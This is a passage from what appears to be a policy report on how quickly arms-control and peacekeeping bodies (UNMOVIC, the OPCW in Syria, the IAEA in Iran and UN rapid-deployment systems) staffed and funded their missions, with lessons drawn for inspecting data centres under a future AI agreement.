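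The objection is therefore largely right about why Iraq admitted inspectors, but it does not explain how UNMOVIC moved so quickly afterwards. No threat could have produced 100 trained inspectors by the end of December if nobody had recruited them. The Iraqi cases are better evidence about how to staff an inspectorate than about how to get a government to accept one.

Most arms control agreements assume that their members will comply, as Zanders points out, but UNSCOM did not. The Herald doubted that even Iran, Syria or North Korea would admit inspectors with such wide powers, and nobody could realistically threaten the United States or China into doing so. Iraq never had a chance to inspect anybody else, but inspectors under an AI agreement would depend on each government wanting something it could get only by admitting them, such as access to the other side's data centres.

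## The chemical weapons inspectorate: four years of preparation, then Syria in 2013

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, is a permanent inspectorate whose members chose to join, whereas the Security Council set up both Iraq inspectorates to deal with a single country that had little choice about admitting them. The OPCW is probably the closest existing model for the new organisation that Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend for a multilateral AI treaty. Its first inspections began more than four years after governments signed the treaty that created it. In 2013, however, its inspectors were in Damascus four days after it decided to send them.

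### Waiting for the 65th ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare and destroy any they have, and open weapons sites and parts of their civilian chemical industry to inspectors. The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993. It would take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, but no sooner than two years after opening for signature. The OPCW's spokesman told the Stanley Center that people had expected it to take effect about two years earlier than it did.

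At the signing, governments also created the OPCW Preparatory Commission, which first met 26 days later. According to its *Final Report* (1997), the Commission divided its work into two phases. In the first, up to 123 staff drafted rules and specified equipment. The second would start automatically with the 65th ratification and last until the convention took effect. This phase added 106 posts and had a separate budget, which the Commission reviewed every year to keep it ready. When the 65th ratification came, the second-phase budget of 30.4 million guilders took effect the same day.

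| Date | Days after signature | Days after 65th ratification | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1996 | 1,387 | 0 | The second phase and its budget begin |
| Early January 1997 | About 1,455 | About 70 | 148 trainee inspectors start their course |
| 29 April 1997 | 1,567 | 180 | The convention enters into force |
| 19 May 1997 | 1,587 | 200 | The OPCW sends members its list of inspectors |
| June 1997 | From 1,600 | From 213 | Inspections begin |
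| 11 November 1997 | 1,763 | 376 | Inspectors have visited every declared weapons store |
| End of 1998 | About 2,180 | About 790 | The OPCW has 205 inspectors |

The Americans and Soviets started inspections 206 days after signing the INF Treaty, and the OPCW took about as long after the 65th ratification. Before then, most of the time went to waiting for parliaments to ratify. The Commission had planned for the second phase to start as early as 16 July 1994, so it evidently thought 18 months of groundwork could be enough.

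Four years of preparation would almost certainly be too long for an AI treaty, because by the end, rules written at the start would probably describe systems that companies had long since stopped using.

### The first 111 inspectors

The trainees spent 20 weeks at 24 locations in 14 countries, and 135 of them finished. The OPCW could hire only people whose governments had ratified the convention, so it took on 111 of the graduates when the convention entered into force. It hired 14 of the other 24 later that year. The 111 included 42 industrial chemists and chemical production specialists, 29 munitions specialists and 17 analytical chemists, according to the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003).

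Some of the course's final exercises, trial inspections at real sites, took place after 29 April, so the inspectors were employed on the first day but probably not quite ready. This caused little delay, because members had 30 days to submit their declarations and the inspectors had nothing to check until they received them. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) counts inspection missions from 1 June, three days after that deadline. The first missions were to plants where the United States was destroying its chemical weapons.

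By the end of 1997 the OPCW had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries, and had inspected all the declared weapons factories within the convention's time limits. But only 31 of the 87 governments that owed a declaration submitted it on time, and at the end of the year 32 of the 105 members had still not submitted one. Declarations to an AI inspectorate could also be late if governments do not know which data centres on their territory an agreement covers.

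The OPCW had little difficulty finding recruits. Up to 1,500 people applied for the second course, and the OPCW selected 79 of them, from 37 countries (OPCW 1998). Many countries have chemical industries and armies that train people to deal with chemical weapons, so the OPCW could recruit from a wide range of countries without running out of qualified candidates.

Members could reject individual inspectors without giving a reason, and many did. Some refused all nationals of particular countries. Two governments rejected so many inspectors that the OPCW warned them it might struggle to operate, and both then dealt with the problem.

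### Money and equipment in 1997

The budget started automatically, but two weeks before the convention took effect, 97 states still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders, more than a third of the 1996 budget for the second phase.

The OPCW then needed a budget of its own. Its members first met in May 1997 and took more than 70 decisions, most of which the Preparatory Commission had already worked out, according to the Arms Control Association. But disputes over the new director-general's contract and the list of approved equipment delayed the budget, according to the Acronym Institute. Members adopted it on 23 May, nine days before the period in which inspections began.

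This budget depended on assessed contributions, which members owe under a fixed scale. Many paid late, so the OPCW had to postpone hiring and buying equipment over the summer. When most of the money arrived in the last three months of the year, it had too few personnel and procurement officers to spend it. It finished 1997 with 36.1 million of its 88.8 million guilders unspent. Some of the surplus came from poor forecasts, since the OPCW had expected 950 chemical plants in one category and members declared 265. Still, a shortage of money in an inspectorate's first months can cause delays that later funding cannot make up.

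The Preparatory Commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment and had some of its members test the most important ones. But it worked by consensus, so any of its 162 member states could block a decision, and it never agreed on a final list of what inspectors could use. The treaty's members adopted a list at their first meeting, but governments still restricted approved equipment during 37 of the inspections in 1997, which made the work slower and harder.

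The OPCW's modified gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer resembles what AI inspectors would need. The standard instrument identifies the chemicals in a sample, which could expose a company's trade secrets, so the OPCW had it modified to work in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention. At the end of 1997, almost five years after the signing, the modified version was still in its final tests, and the OPCW's database covered less than 10% of the compounds it probably needed. Inspectors took no analytical equipment with them that year and used the host's when they needed a sample tested.

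A device for checking AI chips would also have to confirm what the agreement covers and reveal as little else as possible. The OPCW took years to adapt an instrument that chemists already used routinely, whereas the devices that Baker and colleagues describe still need basic research. But the OPCW still inspected weapons stores and factories without the analyser, because inspectors could count munitions and look at buildings.

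### Four days to Damascus

Syria had never joined the convention. On 21 August 2013, during its civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September it agreed a plan with Russia, Syria's main ally, to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. Syria applied to join the convention the same day and offered to follow it provisionally until it took effect for Syria a month later. Within about a week, Syria gave the OPCW a first account of its weapons.

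The OPCW's governing council approved a detailed timetable on 27 September, and the Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118 the same day. Inspectors had to start by 1 October.

| Date | Days after the decisions | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | 4 | 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff arrive |
| 6 October 2013 | 9 | Syrian workers start destroying weapons and equipment |
| 11 October 2013 | 14 | The team has about 60 people and has inspected three sites |
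| 27 October 2013 | 30 | Inspectors have visited 21 of 23 declared sites |
| 31 October 2013 | 34 | The OPCW reports that the declared production equipment no longer works |
| 23 June 2014 | 269 | The last declared chemicals leave Syria |

The team drove from Beirut with visas from the Syrian government, according to the OPCW's *News release from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2013). The Courier reported that the deadline for eliminating the weapons was the shortest OPCW experts had ever faced, and that this was their first mission in a country at war.

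The inspectors could leave so quickly because the OPCW already employed them. It had trained them and given them experience at other chemical weapons sites. It also kept people and equipment ready for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. In 2003 the OPCW described exercises for this that ranged from simple call-outs to full-scale trial inspections. It was still working out then how to move large teams with heavy or dangerous equipment at short notice, but in Syria it started with a small team.

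The OPCW had no experience of protecting staff in a war zone, so the UN provided most of the support they needed there. *Syria's CW declaration*, from The Trench, describes how the OPCW led the technical work while the UN handled security, logistics, communications, administration and contact with the Syrian government and opposition groups. The two organisations planned a support base in Cyprus for staff who did not need to be in Syria. The first inspectors did not have to wait for the Joint Mission, which the two organisations formally created on 16 October, 15 days after that team arrived.

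They also didn't have to wait for donors, because the OPCW was already paying their salaries. The later work needed extra money, so the OPCW and the UN opened trust funds for voluntary contributions. The OPCW's fund for destroying the chemicals eventually received about €50 million. Donors to the funds included Canada, Germany, Japan, the United States and the European Union. Denmark and Norway also provided ships to carry the chemicals out of Syria, and the United States provided one on which the most dangerous chemicals were neutralised at sea.

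Syria had until 1 November to destroy its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions, and it finished a day early. Syrian workers did much of this with ordinary cutting tools while inspectors watched. Two sites were too dangerous to visit. Inspectors later checked one, near Aleppo, using footage from sealed cameras that Syrian personnel carried there. Removing the chemicals was much harder, because it needed lorries, ships and safe roads. The most dangerous chemicals were due to leave by the end of 2013, but the first shipment did not sail until January.

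An AI agreement might have a similar gap between its simplest and hardest tasks. A small team could watch a company disconnect a set of chips within days. Making sure nobody reconnected them would take much longer and need far more people.

### The investigators who waited five months

Another team had spent much of 2013 trying to enter Syria. Since the 1980s the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks at a government's request, and his office keeps a roster of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. On 21 March 2013 he announced an investigation of an attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. Within a week he chose the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström to lead it. Sellström's team came mostly from the OPCW and the World Health Organization, which have permanent staff, rather than from the roster.

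By early April an advance group was waiting in Cyprus. Syria had asked for the investigation, but it wanted the team to visit only Khan al-Asal. Britain and France had reported attacks elsewhere, and the Secretary-General wanted access to those places too. Syria and the UN agreed on three sites in late July. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after the announcement.

The Ghouta attack happened three days later. Because the team was already in Damascus, it could visit one of the affected areas on 26 August, after the government agreed. In mid-September it reported clear evidence of sarin.

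The OPCW supplied inspectors for both missions to Syria in 2013. The first took 150 days to arrive and the second took four. Their preparation differed far too little to explain this. The second was faster because Syria, like Iraq in 2002, now faced the threat of an American attack, and its main ally was pressing it to cooperate. The four days are therefore good evidence of how fast a standing inspectorate can move once a government agrees, but they do not include the months in which Syria refused.

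Syria's joining the convention did not guarantee inspectors prompt access. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, another suburb of Damascus. The OPCW had a permanent team for investigating reports of chemical weapons use, and its investigators were in Damascus by 14 April. They could not visit the site for another week. Syrian and Russian officials said the area was unsafe, and a UN security team sent to check it came under fire. Western governments suspected that someone was using the delay to remove evidence.

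The investigators reached the site on 21 April, two weeks after the attack. They later found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used chlorine, a conclusion that Syria and Russia rejected. The delay made that dispute harder to settle, since nobody could prove what had happened at the site in the meantime. At a data centre, a company could delete records in far less than a week. An AI agreement would need to require companies to preserve records from the moment inspectors ask for access.

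### What Syria did not declare

The OPCW-UN Joint Mission ended on 30 September 2014 and credits itself with "the timely elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme". It eliminated the stocks that Syria had declared, which was a considerable achievement. But the declaration was incomplete, although according to The Trench it covered about a third more than outsiders had assumed.

The OPCW set up a separate team in 2014 to examine the gaps in Syria's declaration. Over the next ten years the team raised 26 problems and resolved only seven. Some of the 26 concerned chemicals or sites that Syria had not declared. In April 2017 sarin killed people again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators working for the UN and the OPCW blamed the government. Syria had therefore either kept some of its old stock or made more.

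The search became easier only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the OPCW to look for what remained. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might have had some connection with chemical weapons. At the end of that year, more than 12 years after its first team reached Damascus, the OPCW still could not confirm that it knew about the whole programme.

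The fast start was not to blame for this, since inspectors who arrived a month later would have received the same false declaration. The tight timetable may have helped, because most of the weapons were destroyed while Syria was under the greatest pressure. But the inspectors' early success was limited to 23 sites that Syria had chosen to name. A government could similarly open its declared data centres within days while moving chips to others that inspectors knew nothing about.

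Challenge inspections exist for suspicions of this kind, but no member has requested one. The OPCW (2025) reports that governments have instead asked for less formal missions, such as those in Syria. They may fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused government would demand one in return. An AI agreement could also allow challenge inspections, but the OPCW's record suggests that governments might be reluctant to request them even when they had strong suspicions.

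### Seven years and out

The OPCW calls itself a non-career organisation, and its professional staff can normally serve for no more than seven years in total. According to the OPCW (2023), the limit covers nearly all of them except language staff. An inspectorate of 200 would have to replace almost 30 people a year even if everyone stayed for the full seven years. Replacing them takes time. The OPCW's *Vacancy Notice* (2017) for inspectors stayed open for 114 days, and successful candidates started with a two-year contract and six months' probation.

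A limit like this gives more countries a turn at supplying staff, brings in recent knowledge and makes it harder for any group to control the organisation. But experience with chemical weapons is becoming rarer as countries finish destroying them, so the OPCW cannot easily hire replacements who know as much as the people leaving.

Under the tenure limit, an inspector hired in 2013 would normally have had to leave by 2020, four years before Syria's new government opened its sites. Without an exception, nobody on the professional staff could have worked on the case from the first visit until the sites were opened. Written records help, but a new inspector may not notice that an official's story has changed since 2014.

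OPCW members have repeatedly made exceptions to the seven-year limit on staff service. One decision let some staff who checked the destruction of weapons stay for up to ten years. In 2022 the OPCW adopted separate rules for rehiring former inspectors. The OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might make it less effective. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) allowed former staff more generally to be rehired in exceptional cases, but it kept the seven-year limit.

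Technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so an AI inspectorate might benefit from more turnover, but it would also need people who remembered what a government or company had said several years earlier. It could set short terms for its technical specialists and let the staff who follow each country stay longer.

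## The IAEA in Iran: expanding an existing inspectorate

IAEA inspectors were already working at Iran's main nuclear sites when Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in November 2013, whereas the OPCW had to send its inspectors to Damascus. Iran's limits took effect 57 days after the agreement, and the IAEA confirmed the most important one the same day. But Iran has kept the agency out of those sites since June 2025, although the IAEA still has trained staff, a budget and a legal right to inspect.

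The IAEA had a head start in Iran because a safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors. By 2016, safeguards covered 18 nuclear facilities and nine other locations in Iran, according to the IAEA (2016). A new deal could therefore expand the inspectors' work without first creating an inspectorate.

### The interim deal of 2013

The dispute was mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Iran had been enriching some of its uranium to 20%.

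On 24 November 2013 Iran reached a six-month deal in Geneva with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5% and install no more centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. Inspectors could visit its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day and enter the workshops where it made centrifuges. In return, the other governments eased some sanctions.

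The governments spent most of the 57 days deciding what the text meant in practice. According to the IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014), they kept the agency informed about their talks and included it in some of them, which allowed it to write a detailed monitoring plan. On 12 January the governments agreed to start on the 20th, and the next day they formally asked the IAEA to do the monitoring. The agency was ready a week later only because it had already been planning.

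In his *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* on 24 January, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said the agency would need to nearly double the staff it devoted to Iran, buy more equipment and analyse more samples. The board did not approve the work until that day, four days after monitoring began, and Amano was still asking governments for most of the money.

The IAEA could start work because it already employed people who knew the plants. On 20 January 2014, it confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5% at Natanz and Fordow (Business Standard, 2014).

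### The 2015 agreement

The governments extended the interim deal while they negotiated a longer-term one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The plan capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years, but these limits did not take effect immediately.

| Date | Days after the agreement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | 0 | The governments reach agreement |
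| 20 July 2015 | 6 | The UN Security Council endorses it and asks the IAEA to monitor it |
| 25 August 2015 | 42 | The IAEA's board authorises the monitoring |
| 18 October 2015 | 96 | Adoption Day, when preparations formally begin |
| 16 January 2016 | 186 | Implementation Day, when the main limits and sanctions relief begin |
| 1 March 2016 | 231 | A new IAEA office for Iran replaces a task force |

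The US Congress and Iran's parliament reviewed the agreement before Adoption Day. Iran's preparations took up the 90 days after Adoption Day. It put about 11,000 centrifuges into monitored storage, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. It also had to reduce its uranium stock and disable the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. IAEA inspectors checked this work on site.

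Iran had good reason to hurry, because the main sanctions relief would begin only when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the required nuclear steps. Sudan had much less to gain by admitting peacekeepers to Darfur quickly.

Some of the preparation was technical paperwork. The text that the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed required, by Implementation Day, an agreed template for describing each type of centrifuge and an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three of them. An AI agreement would need similar documents for chips, because a limit on computing power is hard to check if one side counts a chip's theoretical maximum speed and the other counts the speed it achieves in use.

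The IAEA estimated in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2015) that its own preparations would cost €160,000 a month, or about half a million euros over the 90 days. The cost was low partly because the agency had already expanded for the interim deal. It had 78% more staff working on Iran under the interim deal than before 2014, and 120% more under the 2015 agreement, so about two-thirds of the growth came before the larger agreement took effect. The time inspectors spent in the field rose by 90% under the interim deal and was 100% above its original level under the 2015 agreement.

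The IAEA gave these increases as percentages, without a headcount. It budgeted €2.2 million a year for the inspectors who would check the 2015 limits. At an assumed cost of €150,000 a year per inspector, that would pay for about 15 people. Others worked on Iran under separate budgets, but the addition was evidently small compared with the missions in Kosovo or Iraq.

### Who paid

Governments paid for nearly all the extra monitoring with voluntary contributions, on top of what they owed to the IAEA's regular budget. The spending figure in the table comes from the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), and the estimates come from what the IAEA told its board beforehand.

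| Period | Total | Regular budget | Voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months of the interim deal (estimate) | €6.0 million | €0.5 million | €5.5 million |
| Extension to June 2015 (estimate) | €5.5 million | About €0.5 million | About €5.0 million |
| Whole interim deal and preparations for the 2015 agreement (spent) | €15.2 million | €1.0 million | €14.2 million |
| 2016 under the 2015 agreement (estimate) | €9.2 million | None | €9.2 million |

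Thirty-one governments contributed to the €14.2 million, but money was sometimes short. In August 2015 the agency expected to run out of contributions for the interim deal by the end of September, before Adoption Day. By late February 2016 it had €8.8 million available, almost enough for the year. No shortage appears to have stopped the inspections, probably because the governments that had negotiated the deal were eager for it to work.

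Amano was still asking for predictable long-term funding three days after Implementation Day, according to UN News' *Long-term funding crucial to monitoring nuclear agreement with Iran* (2016). The IAEA expected to check compliance with some of the limits for 15 years, and donors can lose interest long before that period ends.

The €9.2 million a year is a poor guide to what an AI inspectorate would cost, because it covered only the additional work of an agency that already had laboratories, training courses and managers. Ilgar, of the news agency Trend, reports that the IAEA's regular safeguards budget for 2016 was €133.1 million, more than 14 times as much.

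### Which inspectors Iran would accept

In the 2015 agreement, Iran promised to increase the number of approved IAEA inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months of implementation. Presumably only some of them would be in Iran at once. Iran also had to issue long-term visas and provide offices at its nuclear sites. By February 2016, it had issued the visas the IAEA requested.

Iran would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. It had none with the United States, so it could go on refusing Americans. A similar rule in an AI agreement could make qualified inspectors much harder to find if it excluded one of the few countries with many AI specialists.

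The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures in 2021. The older safeguards agreement remained in force, but it allows Iran to reject inspectors.

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors who, the IAEA (2023) said, had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. Together with one earlier withdrawal, this removed about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in Iran, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the decision retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain.

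Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, called Iran's action unprecedented. But the IAEA's board took no action against Iran at its meeting that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

A minimum number of accepted inspectors would not have prevented this, because Iran could have accepted 150 people and still excluded the ones who understood centrifuges best. An AI inspectorate would be even more vulnerable if only a few of its inspectors could interpret the records of a large training run. The agreement could require a government to accept a replacement with the same expertise before it removes an inspector. It could also limit how many inspectors a government may remove in a year.

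### No access since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that day, so the visit never took place. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

The United States joined the war, which lasted 12 days and included strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Inspectors have not been able to examine the bombed sites since. The agency had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency no longer knows where that uranium is or how much remains.

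In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran abandoned the arrangement two months later, after UN sanctions had returned and the IAEA's board had passed another resolution criticizing Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, which started another war and made it less likely that inspectors would return soon.

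The board then tried to pressure Iran. In June 2026 it demanded access to Iran's nuclear facilities and information about the uranium, according to Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026). In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran allowed an inspection that month, but only at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian uranium.

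In a report on 13 November, Grossi suggested gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, said the IAEA would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he also suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Grossi repeated his proposal to the board on 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

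In a joint statement, China, Russia and Iran said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats stopped and Iran received credible assurances that they would not happen again. The Hezbollah-run channel Al-Manar reported the statement in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Because China and Russia are permanent members of the Security Council, the board's referral is unlikely to lead to new pressure from the Council.

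This is an extreme case, because few inspected countries are bombed. Iran's fear that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets is not absurd, although it also gives Iran a convenient reason to hide what happened to the uranium. Iran had also restricted inspections before the bombing. More staff or money would have done little to help the IAEA overcome the restrictions before or after it.

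### What an AI agreement could borrow

No international body has inspectors trained to examine data centres and already entitled to enter them. An AI body modelled on the IAEA, as some have proposed, would have to build what the IAEA already had in Iran in 2013. Its first mission would probably be more like the early work of UNSCOM or the OPCW than the IAEA's expansion in Iran. Governments could still follow the Iranian precedent to carry out a second, larger agreement quickly.

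Governments negotiating an AI agreement could begin with an interim deal that puts a few inspectors in place, as Baker recommends. The interim deal with Iran held back the country's nuclear programme while negotiators worked on the full agreement, and it gave the IAEA almost two years of practice before that agreement took effect. A temporary cap on the largest AI training runs could serve a similar purpose, especially if the main negotiations were long, because AI companies would otherwise keep improving their systems throughout.

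An AI agreement could also make rewards depend on preparation, as the Iran deal did. For instance, a government might get access to restricted chips only after inspectors confirmed that it had registered its data centres and disconnected any chips above an agreed limit. This would work less well between the United States and China if neither had much to offer that the other wanted.

The Iranian deadlines for inspecting undeclared sites would need more changes for an AI agreement. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at such a site and requested access, Iran had 14 days to resolve the matter with the agency. A commission of the agreement's eight participants then had up to seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the European Union and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and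 China. The process could take 24 days in all. Uranium leaves traces that are hard to remove in that time, but a company could move an AI model within hours. An agreement with only two parties would also have no majority to settle the dispute.

Governments might also want assurance that nobody will use inspectors' findings to plan an attack on their data centres. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. An AI agreement could include a similar promise for declared data centres. This wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would give governments worried about an attack one less reason to keep inspectors out.

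## Rosters and funds arranged in advance

The IAEA already employed inspectors and managers, so it could start its extra work in Iran before its board approved that work. Most organisations that send people abroad in a crisis have few staff to spare, so they try to arrange people and money beforehand. The UN has done this for decades with reserve funds, small expert teams and lists of troops. These have helped most when the obstacle was paperwork or purchasing, and least when a government did not want to send anyone.

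### What a name on a list is worth

A roster may be little more than a list of names. Some of the people on it will be unable to leave within days because they lack recent training, medical or security clearance, or an employer who will release them. The inspected state will reject others.

Suppose an inspectorate has 200 people on its roster. Training is up to date for 80% of them, and 80% of those have their clearances. Employers release 60% of the people who remain, and the inspected state accepts 70% of those released. Only about 54 can go. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate which improvements would help most. Bringing everybody's training up to date would raise the number to 67. If employers instead promised in advance to release their staff, so that 95% of the people with training and clearance could leave, it would rise to 85. UNMOVIC kept far more people on its roster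 than it planned to have in Iraq at once.

### Rwanda and the standby arrangements

In the early 1990s the UN began asking governments which troops and equipment they might provide for peacekeeping, and how quickly. Governments could still refuse any particular mission under these standby arrangements. Laegreid notes that the resulting list gave UN officials a clearer picture of what might be available but did not guarantee any troops.

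In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council authorised 5,500 troops for the UN peacekeeping mission there, UNAMIR II. Nineteen governments had troops on standby at the time, but Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali reported the following January that none had agreed to contribute.

Officials knew from the standby list whom to ask, but the list could not supply the infantry that the mission needed most. Governments offered other help. The United Nations (1994) listed a medical company from Australia, a communications company from Canada, a surgical team from Romania, 20 water and fuel trucks from Italy, and eight transport helicopters from Russia. But no government with fully equipped units offered one, and most offers came with conditions. The UN was still waiting for Ghana to confirm that it would bring the depleted battalion in Kigali up to strength, and ten armoured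 vehicles had to come from the UN mission in Somalia.

In January 1995 Boutros-Ghali proposed a "strategic reserve" for such emergencies, but the UN never created it. The reserve's units would have stayed in their home countries but trained to the same standards and exercised together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?*. Some governments replied that using such a force in internal conflicts would erode state sovereignty, as *Special Committee calls for careful study of 'rapid reaction force'* records.

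### A brigade that never assembled

Seven governments tried to build something similar themselves. In December 1996 Austria, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden founded the Standby High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG) so that they could give the UN 5,000 well-trained troops in under 15 days. Koops tells its history in *Das Ende der multinationalen UN-Eingreiftruppe (SHIRBRIG)* (2011). In its last months he advised the brigade on lessons learned. He regrets its closure but is frank about its failures.

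The brigade's troops stayed in their national armies. Its only permanent part was a headquarters near Copenhagen with up to 20 officers, who planned missions and set training standards. In 2000, the UN asked for a force to monitor the ceasefire between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and SHIRBRIG sent about 1,300 soldiers within 60 days. It also provided the mission's headquarters and commander. Most observers considered this a success, but SHIRBRIG had promised almost four times as many soldiers in under 15 days.

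SHIRBRIG never deployed its full 5,000 troops. Its members had kept the right to decide case by case whether to take part, so the UN still could not count on the brigade.

The small headquarters was much more useful. In 2003 its officers produced the planning documents for a mission in Côte d'Ivoire within ten days and set up the headquarters of another mission in Liberia. In 2004, 17 of them formed the core of the UN's advance mission in Sudan. These officers already worked together, and sending them required far less of their governments than sending a battalion.

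SHIRBRIG closed for several reasons. Many members had troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, and from 2004 its EU participants also promised troops to the EU's own rapid-reaction units. UN planners came to see SHIRBRIG's Copenhagen officers as rivals, and most members repeatedly rejected an Austrian proposal for a permanent liaison officer in New York. Developing countries, which supplied many of the UN's peacekeepers, resented a mainly Western brigade that used the UN's name. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden pressed for closure in 2008, and the brigade shut down on 30 June 2009. Only two of its 23 members and observers answered a questionnaire about what they had learned.

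### The 60-day pledge

The standby arrangements outlasted SHIRBRIG. The Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, launched in 2015, replaced them in 2016. UN officials now check a unit's readiness instead of relying on the government's word. The levels below come from the United Nations' *What we do*.

| Level | What has happened | Expected time to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government has registered the unit | No estimate |
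| 2 | A UN team has visited and found that it meets the standards | 180 days |
| 3 | Its lists of people and equipment match UN requirements | 120 days |
| Rapid deployment | A UN team has verified that people and equipment are available | 60 days |

Few units reach the top level, rapid deployment. In December 2016, 131 units were at Level 1, 42 at Level 2 and seven at the rapid deployment level, according to the United Nations' *Uniformed Capability Requirements for UN Peacekeeping* (2016). The United Nations now counts 14 rapid deployment units. Together they have almost 3,000 people, which is just over half the authorised strength of the current force in Haiti and less than an eighth of what the Council authorised for Darfur.

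The United Nations' *The Rapid Deployment Level of the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System* (2023) sets out the rules for joining, which takes most of a year. The UN asks for pledges by October, governments reply by January, and UN officials try to inspect the units before the peacekeeping year starts in July. A government has to show that it has chosen the commander and troops, trained them, cleared them medically and screened them for human rights abuses. All the major equipment has to be present and working. When choosing among units, UN officials also consider how long each country takes to decide, which is sensible given how much parliamentary votes slowed earlier deployments.

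Once the UN requests a unit, the government has five days to accept or refuse, and 60 days from the request to get everything to an agreed port or airport. The UN normally arranges transport from there, so the 60 days do not include the journey. A unit with heavy vehicles could easily spend several more weeks at sea.

While a unit waits, its government earns 25% of what the UN would normally pay to maintain the unit's major equipment. If the government refuses to deploy the unit or deploys it late, it loses this money for the whole waiting period and the unit leaves the rapid deployment level. If the normal maintenance payment were $200,000 a month, the government would earn $50,000 a month and would lose $450,000 by refusing after nine months. Few governments would send soldiers into a dangerous war to keep that much money. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*,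 a government must pledge to deploy "without any restrictions or caveats", but the five-day rule still lets it refuse.

The UN has deployed 13 units from this level, or just over one a year. Another UN page, presumably older, gives 11. Neither count covers refusals or how many days the units took to deploy. The three missions the UN names as recipients, in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the disputed area of Abyei, all began before the readiness system existed. *Managing Peace Operations* (Chen, 2025) points out that the UN has not launched a large mission since 2014. The system has therefore never had to supply most of a large new force, which the standby arrangements failed to do for Rwanda.

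It seems to have improved the quality of the units that arrive. *Ten Years after HIPPO* (Russo, Tadesse and Kotini, 2025) quotes a UN official who called it a "major improvement" because officials could assess units thoroughly and replace poor ones. This is an insider's opinion, but it is plausible, since UNAMIR's Bangladeshi contingent, which came without basic supplies, would probably have failed a verification visit.

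Russo and colleagues also found that missions cannot always absorb units as fast as they can arrive. Helicopters, which the Darfur mission never got enough of, are still scarce. Most armed forces have few to spare, and the UN does not count helicopters as major equipment when it reimburses governments. The waiting payment is based on major equipment, so it presumably does little to attract helicopters either.

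### Teams that leave within days

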